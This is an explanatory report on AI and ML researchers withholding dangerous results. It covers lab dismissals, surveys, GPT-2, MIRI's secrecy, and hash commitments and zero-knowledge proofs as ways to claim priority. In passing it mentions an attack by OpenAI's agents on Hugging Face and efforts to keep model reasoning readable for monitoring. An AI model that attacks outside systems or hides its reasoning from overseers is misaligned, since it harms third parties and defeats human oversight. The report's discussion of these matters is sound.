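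Such clauses may therefore hide some of the evidence about why people leave. A researcher who resigned over publication limits could not safely say so, because she would be criticising her former employer. The small number of public statements like Carlini's may therefore understate how often this happens. Staff at other labs have faced similar terms. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that a group of OpenAI whistleblowers complained of restrictive non-disparagement agreements in 2024.

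### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The dispute was about sharing information with outsiders about the internal design of the company's models, one of its most closely guarded secrets, and not about a paper they wanted to publish.

Many AI models write out their reasoning as they work, which lets people check what they are doing. A 2025 paper led by Korbak and Balesni, with co-authors from several labs, argued for preserving this ability. In the summer of 2026, Balesni and others at OpenAI proposed that companies agree not to adopt designs that would hide the reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, had drafted a similar proposal. On 1 September, the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more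 powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused", and the company began looking for the source of a leak.

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Greenblatt. OpenAI says it dismissed them for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. It had not approved the use of Signal, but said this was not the only reason for the dismissals. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said its investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the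 researchers had described.

The researchers deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company and say that OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it. Korbak says that OpenAI had assigned him to help METR investigate the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, so talking to METR was part of his job. METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor for that investigation. Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says that she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

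Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Outsiders can't settle the matter, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Even if the researchers were sincerely trying to make AI safer, they could have broken a confidentiality rule.

In a similar dispute in April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports.

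These disputes matter for withholding because a researcher with a dangerous result can show it privately to outside experts instead of publishing it. If she can't tell which conversations her employer allows, she risks her job and unvested shares by doing so. Anthropic gives METR's staff much the same access as an employee and has told its own staff in advance to share information with them, except in categories such as model designs. Korbak wants every company to write clear rules for dealing with auditors, and says his former colleagues at OpenAI are now afraid to talk to outsiders at all.

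## Surveys and cases of researchers deciding whether to withhold

In the disputes at OpenAI, the company decided what its staff could share. Researchers have more say when they work at a university, run their own organisation or rebuild someone else's system. A 2019 survey asked many of them about withholding in principle, and two cases from 2018 and 2019 show how some handled work they could withhold.

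### What machine learning researchers said in 2019

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues emailed 3,030 researchers who had papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML in 2015 or 2018. Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, 524 of them (17 percent) answered at least part of the survey. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in academia (80 against 68 percent) and to be PhD students (33 against 20 percent). Everyone in the sample had published at a leading conference, so it excluded anyone who had withheld all their work.

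Zhang and colleagues asked whether research institutions "should practice pre-publication review", which they defined as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publication when work has some chance of causing harm. The discussion had to include the lead and senior authors, last at least an hour and be able to change what they published. Twenty percent of respondents strongly agreed and 39 percent somewhat agreed, while 19 percent somewhat disagreed and 14 percent strongly disagreed.

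The question asked respondents to consider the cost, but its only example was researchers' time, and it did not mention losing priority or a paper. It also asked what institutions should do, not what respondents would do themselves. The 59 percent who agreed were therefore supporting a discussion, and some of them might hold an hour's discussion before every risky paper and still publish them all.

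Zhang and colleagues also asked how openly researchers should share each part of their work. Eighty-four percent said researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22 percent said the same of the trained model. Respondents answered on a scale from 0 to 5, where 3 meant that researchers should feel encouraged to share and 4 that they needed a very strong reason not to. Detailed descriptions of methods averaged 4.5 and trained models 3.5. Most respondents would therefore probably have accepted a team keeping its model private, but only if it published its method.

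People who gave AI safety a higher priority were more likely to support review, but they favoured openness about as much as everyone else. They may have expected review to find few papers worth withholding, or they may not have thought about what review would require of them.

The survey's questions about weapons give some idea of how support falls when an action requires personal sacrifice. Seventy-four percent of respondents opposed research on weapons that choose and fire on their own targets. Fifty-five percent said they would avoid such a project if their own organisation took it up, 45 percent said they would sign a petition, and 31 percent said they would resign or threaten to. Respondents did not have to act on any of these answers. Zhang and colleagues did not ask a similar question about publication, such as whether a researcher would withhold her best paper of the year if colleagues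 thought it dangerous.

These answers are seven years old and predate ChatGPT and the stricter publication rules at frontier labs. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and found that 70 percent wanted more priority for safety research, close to the 68 percent in 2019. But their survey focused mainly on forecasts and risks, so it does not update the figures on publication review.

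### GPT-2's staged release

When Zhang and colleagues ran their survey, OpenAI was still withholding the largest version of GPT-2. According to Hagendorff, OpenAI released a small version with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) in February 2019, versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI feared that GPT-2 would make disinformation and spam cheaper to produce. During the delay, partner universities studied how easily its text fooled people, how others might misuse it and what biases it had.

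The GPT-2 paper described the method well enough for outsiders to attempt a copy. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had trained a full-size version and would release it, partly so that people could see what such programs could do. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. He still doubted that GPT-2 was very dangerous, but he thought researchers should make a habit of restraint before someone built a system that was. Leahy later reported that his copy had never matched the original's performance.

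Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent master's graduates of Brown University, made the opposite choice that August and released their own full-size version, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that others could do the same, and that researchers needed access to such models to develop defences against machine-written text. Their release meant that OpenAI had kept a full-size model from the public for about six months, rather than the nine its own schedule suggests.

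Hagendorff rejects the argument that withholding is pointless because someone else will publish. He cites studies in which people copy one another's moral behaviour, and infers that a researcher who withholds work sets an example. Leahy followed OpenAI's example and publicly explained why he would not release his model. Gokaslan and Cohen released theirs two months later, so his decision did not affect when the public got a full-size model.

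OpenAI gave up little credit by waiting because it had already established priority with its paper. Leahy gave up even less because he had copied a known design, and explaining his decision brought him attention that staying silent would not have. The next year he co-founded EleutherAI, which later released language models larger than GPT-2. He had argued for restraint with one model at one time, without making a lasting commitment to secrecy.

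The same year, the researchers behind Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players, also withheld part of their work. They published their results in *Science* but released only pseudocode, because they thought the full program could harm online poker. By contrast, Hagendorff writes that the scientists who worked out how to predict people's personalities from their online activity would have missed out on a great deal of reputation if they had kept their work secret. They published their methods, and others drew on them to target political advertising.

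It is hard to know how much harm the GPT-2 delay prevented. OpenAI reported "minimal evidence of misuse", but Hagendorff points out that the company mainly watched online communities and could not see private plans or the most skilled attackers. Finding so little evidence could mean that the delay worked, that the model was less dangerous than OpenAI feared, or that OpenAI missed the misuse. Criminals also had other tools, such as an Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence website where anyone could generate fake news on a chosen topic. The delay did give the partner universities time to study the model, and it started a debate about publication that Zhang and colleagues cite as a reason for their questions.

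### MIRI's unpublished research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, went much further than OpenAI. In its *2018 Update* (November 2018), MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. MIRI was trying to understand how to make advanced AI do what people intend, and it feared that the same insights might help others build more powerful AI. It thought this danger was very hard to judge in advance and might call for long delays.

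MIRI also expected secrecy to speed up its work. Its researchers had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone agreed not to share anything. They also expected to spend less time explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders. Withholding was therefore partly a convenience for these researchers, although MIRI relied on their impressions and did not measure their output.

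MIRI expected that publishing less would make it harder to attract new researchers, try out collaborations with them, get outside feedback and raise money, and it called these drawbacks "substantial". It also recognised that other people might make the same discoveries in the meantime, but it worried about wasted effort, not lost priority. MIRI did not list the effect that several years without papers might have on a researcher's next job application.

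MIRI aimed its recruitment pitch at people who would care less about publishing. It wanted very capable programmers and did not require a PhD or any experience in machine learning or research. It offered them important problems, committed colleagues, freedom from writing grant proposals and salaries more flexible than people expected of a non-profit. A programmer who later returned to a software company could prove her skills in an interview, so she had less to lose than a mathematician who wanted to become a professor. MIRI was in effect recruiting from the group that Sauermann and Roach found would give up publishing for little or no extra pay.

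The policy did not stop MIRI from hiring. In *2018 in Review* (2019), MIRI reported that it had added three research staff since its 2017 fundraiser, including Edward Kmett, a well-known programmer, and predicted six to eight hires by the end of 2019. But this count began about a year before MIRI announced the policy, so it is weak evidence of the policy's effect.

Donors did not abandon MIRI either. According to its *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), MIRI received about $6.4 million that year, more than two thirds from one large funder, Open Philanthropy. A large funder can ask about secret work in private, which someone deciding whether to give $100 cannot do. A reader similarly argued in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* that secrecy might suit large private donors but was a poor way to raise money from the public. A MIRI employee replied that readers overestimated the role of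 secrecy, and that MIRI published few details of its projects mainly to keep the flexibility to try unusual things.

By December 2020, MIRI had lost confidence in the research it had started in 2017. Its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the main project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. Some staff were leaving as a result.

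MIRI did not blame secrecy for the failure. Outside reviewers might have found a flaw in the theory sooner, or they might have wasted the team's time with objections. Outsiders can't judge which is more likely without seeing the work. The failure probably hurt the staff's careers more than a failed public project would have, because a public project can still leave behind code, partial results and a few modest papers. MIRI continued to publish some research, including a new mathematical framework for describing agents, so some of the staff still had published work.

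MIRI (2024) later turned to informing policymakers and the public because it had concluded that research on controlling advanced AI had moved far too slowly to prevent disaster. Its staff now need to persuade outsiders, which they can't do with secret work.

### Whether strict norms drive risky research underground

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020), which draws on two workshops, considers the possibility that a "black market" for research could form if conferences refused dangerous papers. Researchers might release the rejected papers somewhere without review, where the work could escape criticism and become more dangerous.

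The institute thinks this is unlikely. Most people who can do advanced AI research work for universities or companies, and they need papers in respected journals or conferences to advance. Releasing a rejected paper elsewhere would do little for their careers. The institute adds that rejected work attracts less attention, while publication in a respected journal can make dubious research look trustworthy.

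The GPT-2 case weakens this reply. OpenAI put the original paper on its own website without conference review, and it became one of the best-known papers in the field. Gokaslan and Cohen announced their copy of the model in a blog post and got press coverage. Researchers can earn credit outside conferences if their work is useful enough, and arXiv makes this easier. But these releases were hardly a black market, because anyone could examine and criticise them.

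DeepNude was a program that turned photographs of women into fake nudes. Its developers sold it to the public and soon withdrew it, but Hagendorff notes that people could still use it through various websites. A conference's refusal would not have deterred the developers, because they wanted customers. MIRI didn't depend on conferences either, and Soares complained that no AI venue suited the kind of result it produced. The institute's reply is therefore more convincing for students and academics who need a conference paper than for famous labs, independent organisations and people selling a product.

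The career pressure that discourages academics from releasing work on a black market outside conferences can also make them less honest with reviewers. Academics who badly need a conference paper have a strong reason to make a dangerous result look safe enough for the conference to accept. Hagendorff lists this as a possible side effect of assessing risks before publication.

The institute proposes a scoring system in which each reviewer would rate how likely each risk is, from 0 to 5, multiply the rating by a weight for how serious the risk would be, and add up the results. A paper rated 4 for a risk weighted 3, and 1 for a risk weighted 5, would score 17. If the reviewers' average score exceeded a set limit, the conference could reject the paper, send it to experts or impose conditions. Authors usually know more about the system they describe than reviewers do, so they could bring a paper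 under the limit by leaving out a few details.

### Ways to reduce the cost of withholding

Authors would have less reason to hide risks if they could get credit for a paper they agreed to withhold. A shared panel of experts could certify that a result was new, important and too dangerous to publish, instead of each university arranging its own private review. A cryptographic record could prove the result's date, but someone would still have to judge its quality. Authors could list the certificate on their CVs, but it would help only if hiring and tenure committees trusted the panel.

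Conferences have reviewed papers for ethical problems without giving credit to authors whose papers they reject. Zhang and colleagues report that NeurIPS rejected four papers on ethical grounds in 2020 after consulting ethics advisers. The conference rules described earlier do not offer such authors a certificate. ACL's extra awards for papers that stay anonymous come closest, but they reward authors for giving up publicity for a few months rather than for giving up publication.

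The Montreal AI Ethics Institute also wants publishers to keep a public list of the papers they reject as too risky and the reasons for rejecting them. The list is meant to expose bias, but it could also give authors a public record of having done the work. However, an entry with enough detail to impress an employer might also give criminals the idea, and some authors would not want their names on a list of dangerous research.

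Some secret government research already goes through confidential peer review. American intelligence agencies have supported a classified journal, the *Journal of Sensitive Cyber Research and Engineering*, where researchers with security clearance can publish for one another and build a reputation among colleagues allowed to read it. A similar journal for dangerous machine learning results would need a way to vet readers, and its papers would still do little for an author applying to a university where nobody could read them.

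Coordinated release dates have a better record, especially in computer security. Three teams independently discovered Meltdown, a flaw in computer processors, and reported it to the manufacturers. The companies prepared fixes for months before the details became public in January 2018, and all three teams received credit. Teams that agree on a shared date don't have to fear being scooped by each other, though a team that nobody knows about could still publish first.

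Machine learning researchers have used a similar delay. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found a way to make ChatGPT repeat text from its training data, including personal information. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later. If rivals would have found the same flaw once every ten months on average, the chance of being scooped during the wait was about 26 percent. Using the structural biology penalty, the expected loss was about 5 percent of citations.

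MIRI feared its research might produce insights that were unsafe to publish. Nobody could say when those insights would become safe, so a fixed publication date would not have suited them.

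## Claiming priority without disclosing the result

A researcher who doesn't know when a result will be safe to publish may still want to prove she found it first. She can do this by publishing a commitment, a token that fixes what she found and when without revealing it. Scientists have used commitments for more than four hundred years, mostly to protect their credit while they finished their work.

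### Anagrams and sealed envelopes

In 1610 Galileo saw what looked like a companion on each side of Saturn. He wrote a Latin sentence saying that the highest planet was triple, jumbled its 37 letters and sent them to Prague, where the astronomer Johannes Kepler tried to decode them and arrived at a different sentence, about two moons of Mars. When Galileo revealed the answer that November, he could use the letters to show that he had made the claim months earlier. But the claim was wrong, because the companions were parts of Saturn's rings, as Christiaan Huygens explained in the 1650s.

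Kepler's attempt also showed that the same letters can spell several sentences, so a dishonest author could wait and choose whichever turned out to be true. This was harder with a short anagram such as Robert Hooke's. In 1676 he published 14 letters in alphabetical order, and two years later he revealed that they spelled *ut tensio, sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force"), now known as Hooke's law.

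An anagram is too short to contain a method. In 1676 Isaac Newton sent Gottfried Leibniz an anagram that stated what his calculus could do but not how it worked. When they later disputed who had invented calculus, the anagram could not settle the question. A Royal Society committee examined old letters and manuscripts instead, and in 1712 it sided with Newton. He was the Society's president and secretly wrote much of the committee's report.

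The French Academy of Sciences offered a more dependable method. From the eighteenth century, a scientist could leave a full account of a discovery with the Academy in a sealed envelope. The Academy recorded and vouched for the date but did not check the science, and it opened the envelope if the author later asked. Antoine Lavoisier deposited a note in November 1772 reporting that sulphur and phosphorus gain weight when they burn, and had it opened the following May.

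Scientists got no career credit for the contents of a sealed envelope until it was opened. The mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin sent one to the Academy of Sciences in Paris in February 1940, while serving in the French army, and died that June. When the Academy opened it in 2000, mathematicians found that he had anticipated parts of the theory of random processes that made Kiyosi Itô famous.

### How a hash commitment works

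A cryptographic hash does the same job without an academy to guard the envelope. It is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. A researcher who has found a cheap way to remove an AI model's safeguards could use one as follows:

1. She saves her manuscript as a file and adds a long random number.
2. She runs a standard program such as SHA-256 on the two together, which produces a string of 64 characters.
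3. She publishes the string somewhere with a date she cannot change, such as a newspaper notice or an arXiv paper.
4. She keeps the file and the random number private.
5. When she wants to claim priority, she releases both. Anyone can run the same program and check that it produces the same 64 characters.

Changing even a comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so she can't substitute another text later, as Galileo could in principle have done. The random number stops rivals from guessing the text. If she had hashed a short sentence without it, a rival could hash a million likely sentences in about a second and look for a match.

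Opening the commitment proves that the text existed by the published date. It doesn't prove that she wrote the text, ran the experiments or got them to work. She could commit to 20 contradictory predictions and later open only the correct one, so readers should ask whether she published other hashes. If she loses the random number or alters the file, she can no longer prove when the text existed.

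### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify a claim about a secret without learning the secret. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the example of a program that adds two private numbers. A user enters 2 and 3, and special software produces the answer, 5, along with a proof that the program ran correctly. Anyone can check the proof, but they can't tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

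Researchers at Google Quantum AI and their co-authors used this method in March 2026. They had found a way for a future quantum computer to use fewer resources to break the cryptography that protects Bitcoin and many other systems. They published the resource estimates in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) so that people would replace the cryptography in time, but withheld the circuits, the exact sequences of operations an attacker would need.

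The proof covers the most resource-intensive step of the attack, which adds two points on a mathematical curve. Ordinary computers can simulate this step, so Babbush and colleagues wrote a program that takes a secret circuit, publishes its SHA-256 hash, and generates 9,024 test inputs from the circuit's own data. The program then checks that the circuit gives the right answer for each input and counts the resources the circuit uses. Because the tests depend on the circuit, the team couldn't pick easy ones. A circuit that failed on more than 1 percent of inputs would have a chance of at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 1 in 2¹³⁰, of passing every test.

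One of the two circuits needed at most 1,175 qubits (the quantum equivalent of bits) and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine how long the attack takes. A commitment has to be exact. The published hashes changed between two versions of the paper, even though the circuits were identical, because the team had switched to hashing the circuit files directly.

The checking program had bugs. Trail of Bits, a security company, used them to forge a proof that a circuit had 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, when it actually used about six million, and the original verification software accepted the proof. Google fixed the bugs, and Trail of Bits says they do not affect Google's scientific claims. But anyone who relies on such a proof has to trust the software as well as the mathematics.

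The circuits stayed ahead of public knowledge for about two months. On 1 June, co-author Craig Gidney congratulated the French researcher André Schrottenloher on matching them. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) presents a complete design that uses about 1.5 percent more qubits and 6.5 to 10 percent fewer Toffoli gates. Gidney (2026) writes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that the key idea was already in a paper he and his colleagues had published four months before the proof.

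Google kept priority, since Schrottenloher credits Babbush and colleagues with the earlier result. But other researchers can build only on a design they can read, so Schrottenloher may receive much of the later credit for the method. Gidney found his improvement about a year before his June post, but the proof dates only from March. Publishing a hash when he found it would have established the earlier date.

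### Why most machine learning results do not fit

A zero-knowledge proof needs a claim that a program can check, such as "this circuit gives the right answer on these inputs". A program can't check the claim "this training method produces better models", because researchers have to train several models, choose fair comparisons and judge whether the improvement would hold for other data and larger models.

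A team could in principle prove something narrower, for example that a secret model with a particular hash answers 90 percent of a public test correctly. Such a proof wouldn't show that the team had kept the test answers out of the training data, or that its new method caused the score. It would also be expensive to produce, because the software has to prove every step of the calculation, and a large model performs a huge number of them. A trusted outsider could test the model privately for far less money.

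Mathematical proofs suit the method much better. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, lets a computer check each logical step, so a team could prove that it had a valid Lean proof of a theorem without revealing the proof. Someone would still have to confirm that the theorem as written in Lean was the one the team claimed to have proved.

### Announcements that rest on reputation

A well-known company can get attention for a result without offering any such proof. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Three former medallists graded its answers. Outsiders could not reproduce the score, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that the company did not explain how the model differed from earlier ones or what each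 problem had cost.

Claims from reputable sources can be wrong. That October, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only found existing solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, said he labels a problem "open" when he personally doesn't know of a solution.

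On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that carries a $1 million prize, along with a Lean version. It also said that an unreleased model had solved more than 100 other long-standing problems, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI did not say which ones or when it would publish the solutions. Mathematicians complained that they could not check the claim. A mathematician close to solving a famous problem also could not know whether OpenAI already had the answer.

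On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. When OpenAI published ten results in August, it did not disclose the number of attempts, which Willison (2026) noticed at the time. Less than a day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The three withdrawn manuscripts were from a group without Lean proofs (thezvi 2026, *New Math from OpenAI*). A company representative said that OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification (Retraction Watch, cited in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*).

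Critics object to more than the errors. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), one mathematician says a paper was so unintelligible that a journal editor would have binned it. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, called the release a demonstration of power, not scholarship. The Indian Express' *'Mathematicians did not ask for this'* also reports that an independent advisory group OpenAI had consulted warned of a two-tier system in which labs with private models outrun everyone else. The group had said on 29 September that it did not endorse testing such models on open problems.

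OpenAI says it wants to enable further progress in mathematics. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company supplied Lean versions of many proofs, keeps earlier versions public when it makes corrections, and will fund workshops to help people understand the results. OpenAI also followed some of the advisory group's recommendations for releasing them, though Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says the company left out the prompts and the computing time for each problem.

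The October release resolves the complaint that nobody could check the September claim, at least for the results with Lean proofs. But Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Navier–Stokes paper did not match its Lean code. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

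Later that month OpenAI again announced a result before releasing it. On 26 October it said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles, has a sound mathematical basis. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Checking a proof before releasing it is sensible, but announcing it first gives OpenAI publicity for a result that may be wrong. Publishing a hash of the proof could have protected its priority without that publicity.

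### The dispute over an enzyme discovery

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that might be useful for editing genes. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents had searched a huge DNA database for 21 hours. The research had not been peer-reviewed, and Anthropic had not established what the system does.

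Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had studied the same system for four years. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he says the group had already made what Anthropic calls Claude's key contribution more than a year earlier, but had not published it. The group had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and he worries that Anthropic trained later models on what they shared. Anthropic denies training Claude on users' conversations, says its biologists cannot see them, and says it knew of no published work on the system.

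If Mestre had published a hash of a draft in 2025, he could now prove that his group had the finding first. Dated drafts and chat records might also persuade people who trust that nobody altered them. None of this evidence would show whether Claude had used his work. Someone independent would have to inspect the training data to settle that. Mathematicians have made a similar allegation about the Navier–Stokes solution, and OpenAI denies the allegation.

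### How an announcement can speed up rivals

Gidney now thinks his team should have published its circuits. Saying that you have a solution but won't share it attracts attention, and he thinks that in a field as small as quantum computing, this could easily increase the number of people working on the problem a hundredfold. He reported that people were setting up a public contest because of the paper. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes a contest on the same problem in which more than 100 participants and their AI agents produced a circuit that beat Google's on the product of qubits and Toffoli gates.

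Knowing that a solution exists can also help others find it. Gidney recalls that George Dantzig, as a student, solved two open problems in statistics because he mistook them for homework. AI labs may respond to each other in the same way. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it spent millions of dollars of computing power on the Millennium Prize Problems, which include Navier–Stokes, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one.

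Announcing a dangerous result without disclosing it can cancel much of the benefit of withholding it, because more people start looking for it. If rivals would take 50 months on average to find the result, and the announcement makes ten times as many people look for it, the wait could fall to about five months. Publishing a hash without naming the topic avoids this because rivals don't learn what to look for, but a zero-knowledge proof can't, since the claim has to be public for anyone to check it.

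### What would satisfy a hiring committee

A hash would be almost useless to a job applicant who hasn't revealed the file behind it. A committee would see 64 meaningless characters and learn only that she had some file on a certain date. The hash becomes useful if she publishes after a rival, because it shows that she did not copy. But conference rules on concurrent work depend on when a paper became public, so reviewers would probably ignore the hash.

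A zero-knowledge proof is more persuasive because it shows that the applicant achieved something specific. Babbush and colleagues could put it in an ordinary paper with their names, the resources the attack requires and a comparison with earlier work, which gives each of them a publication to list on a CV. A committee still couldn't judge how original the hidden method was. Few machine learning researchers who withhold a result could use such a proof, because few of their results are claims that a program can check.

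Announcements work best for people and companies that already have a reputation. A committee might believe a famous lab's account of a secret result, but the lab would get most of the credit unless it explained what the applicant had contributed. The committee would be unlikely to believe a new graduate who made the same claim alone.

The most useful device for a dangerous machine learning result is probably a hash combined with the private expert review described earlier. The expert's signed report could quote the hash. If a committee later questioned the report, the researcher could show her file to a second expert, who could use the hash to confirm that it was the text the first expert had reviewed.
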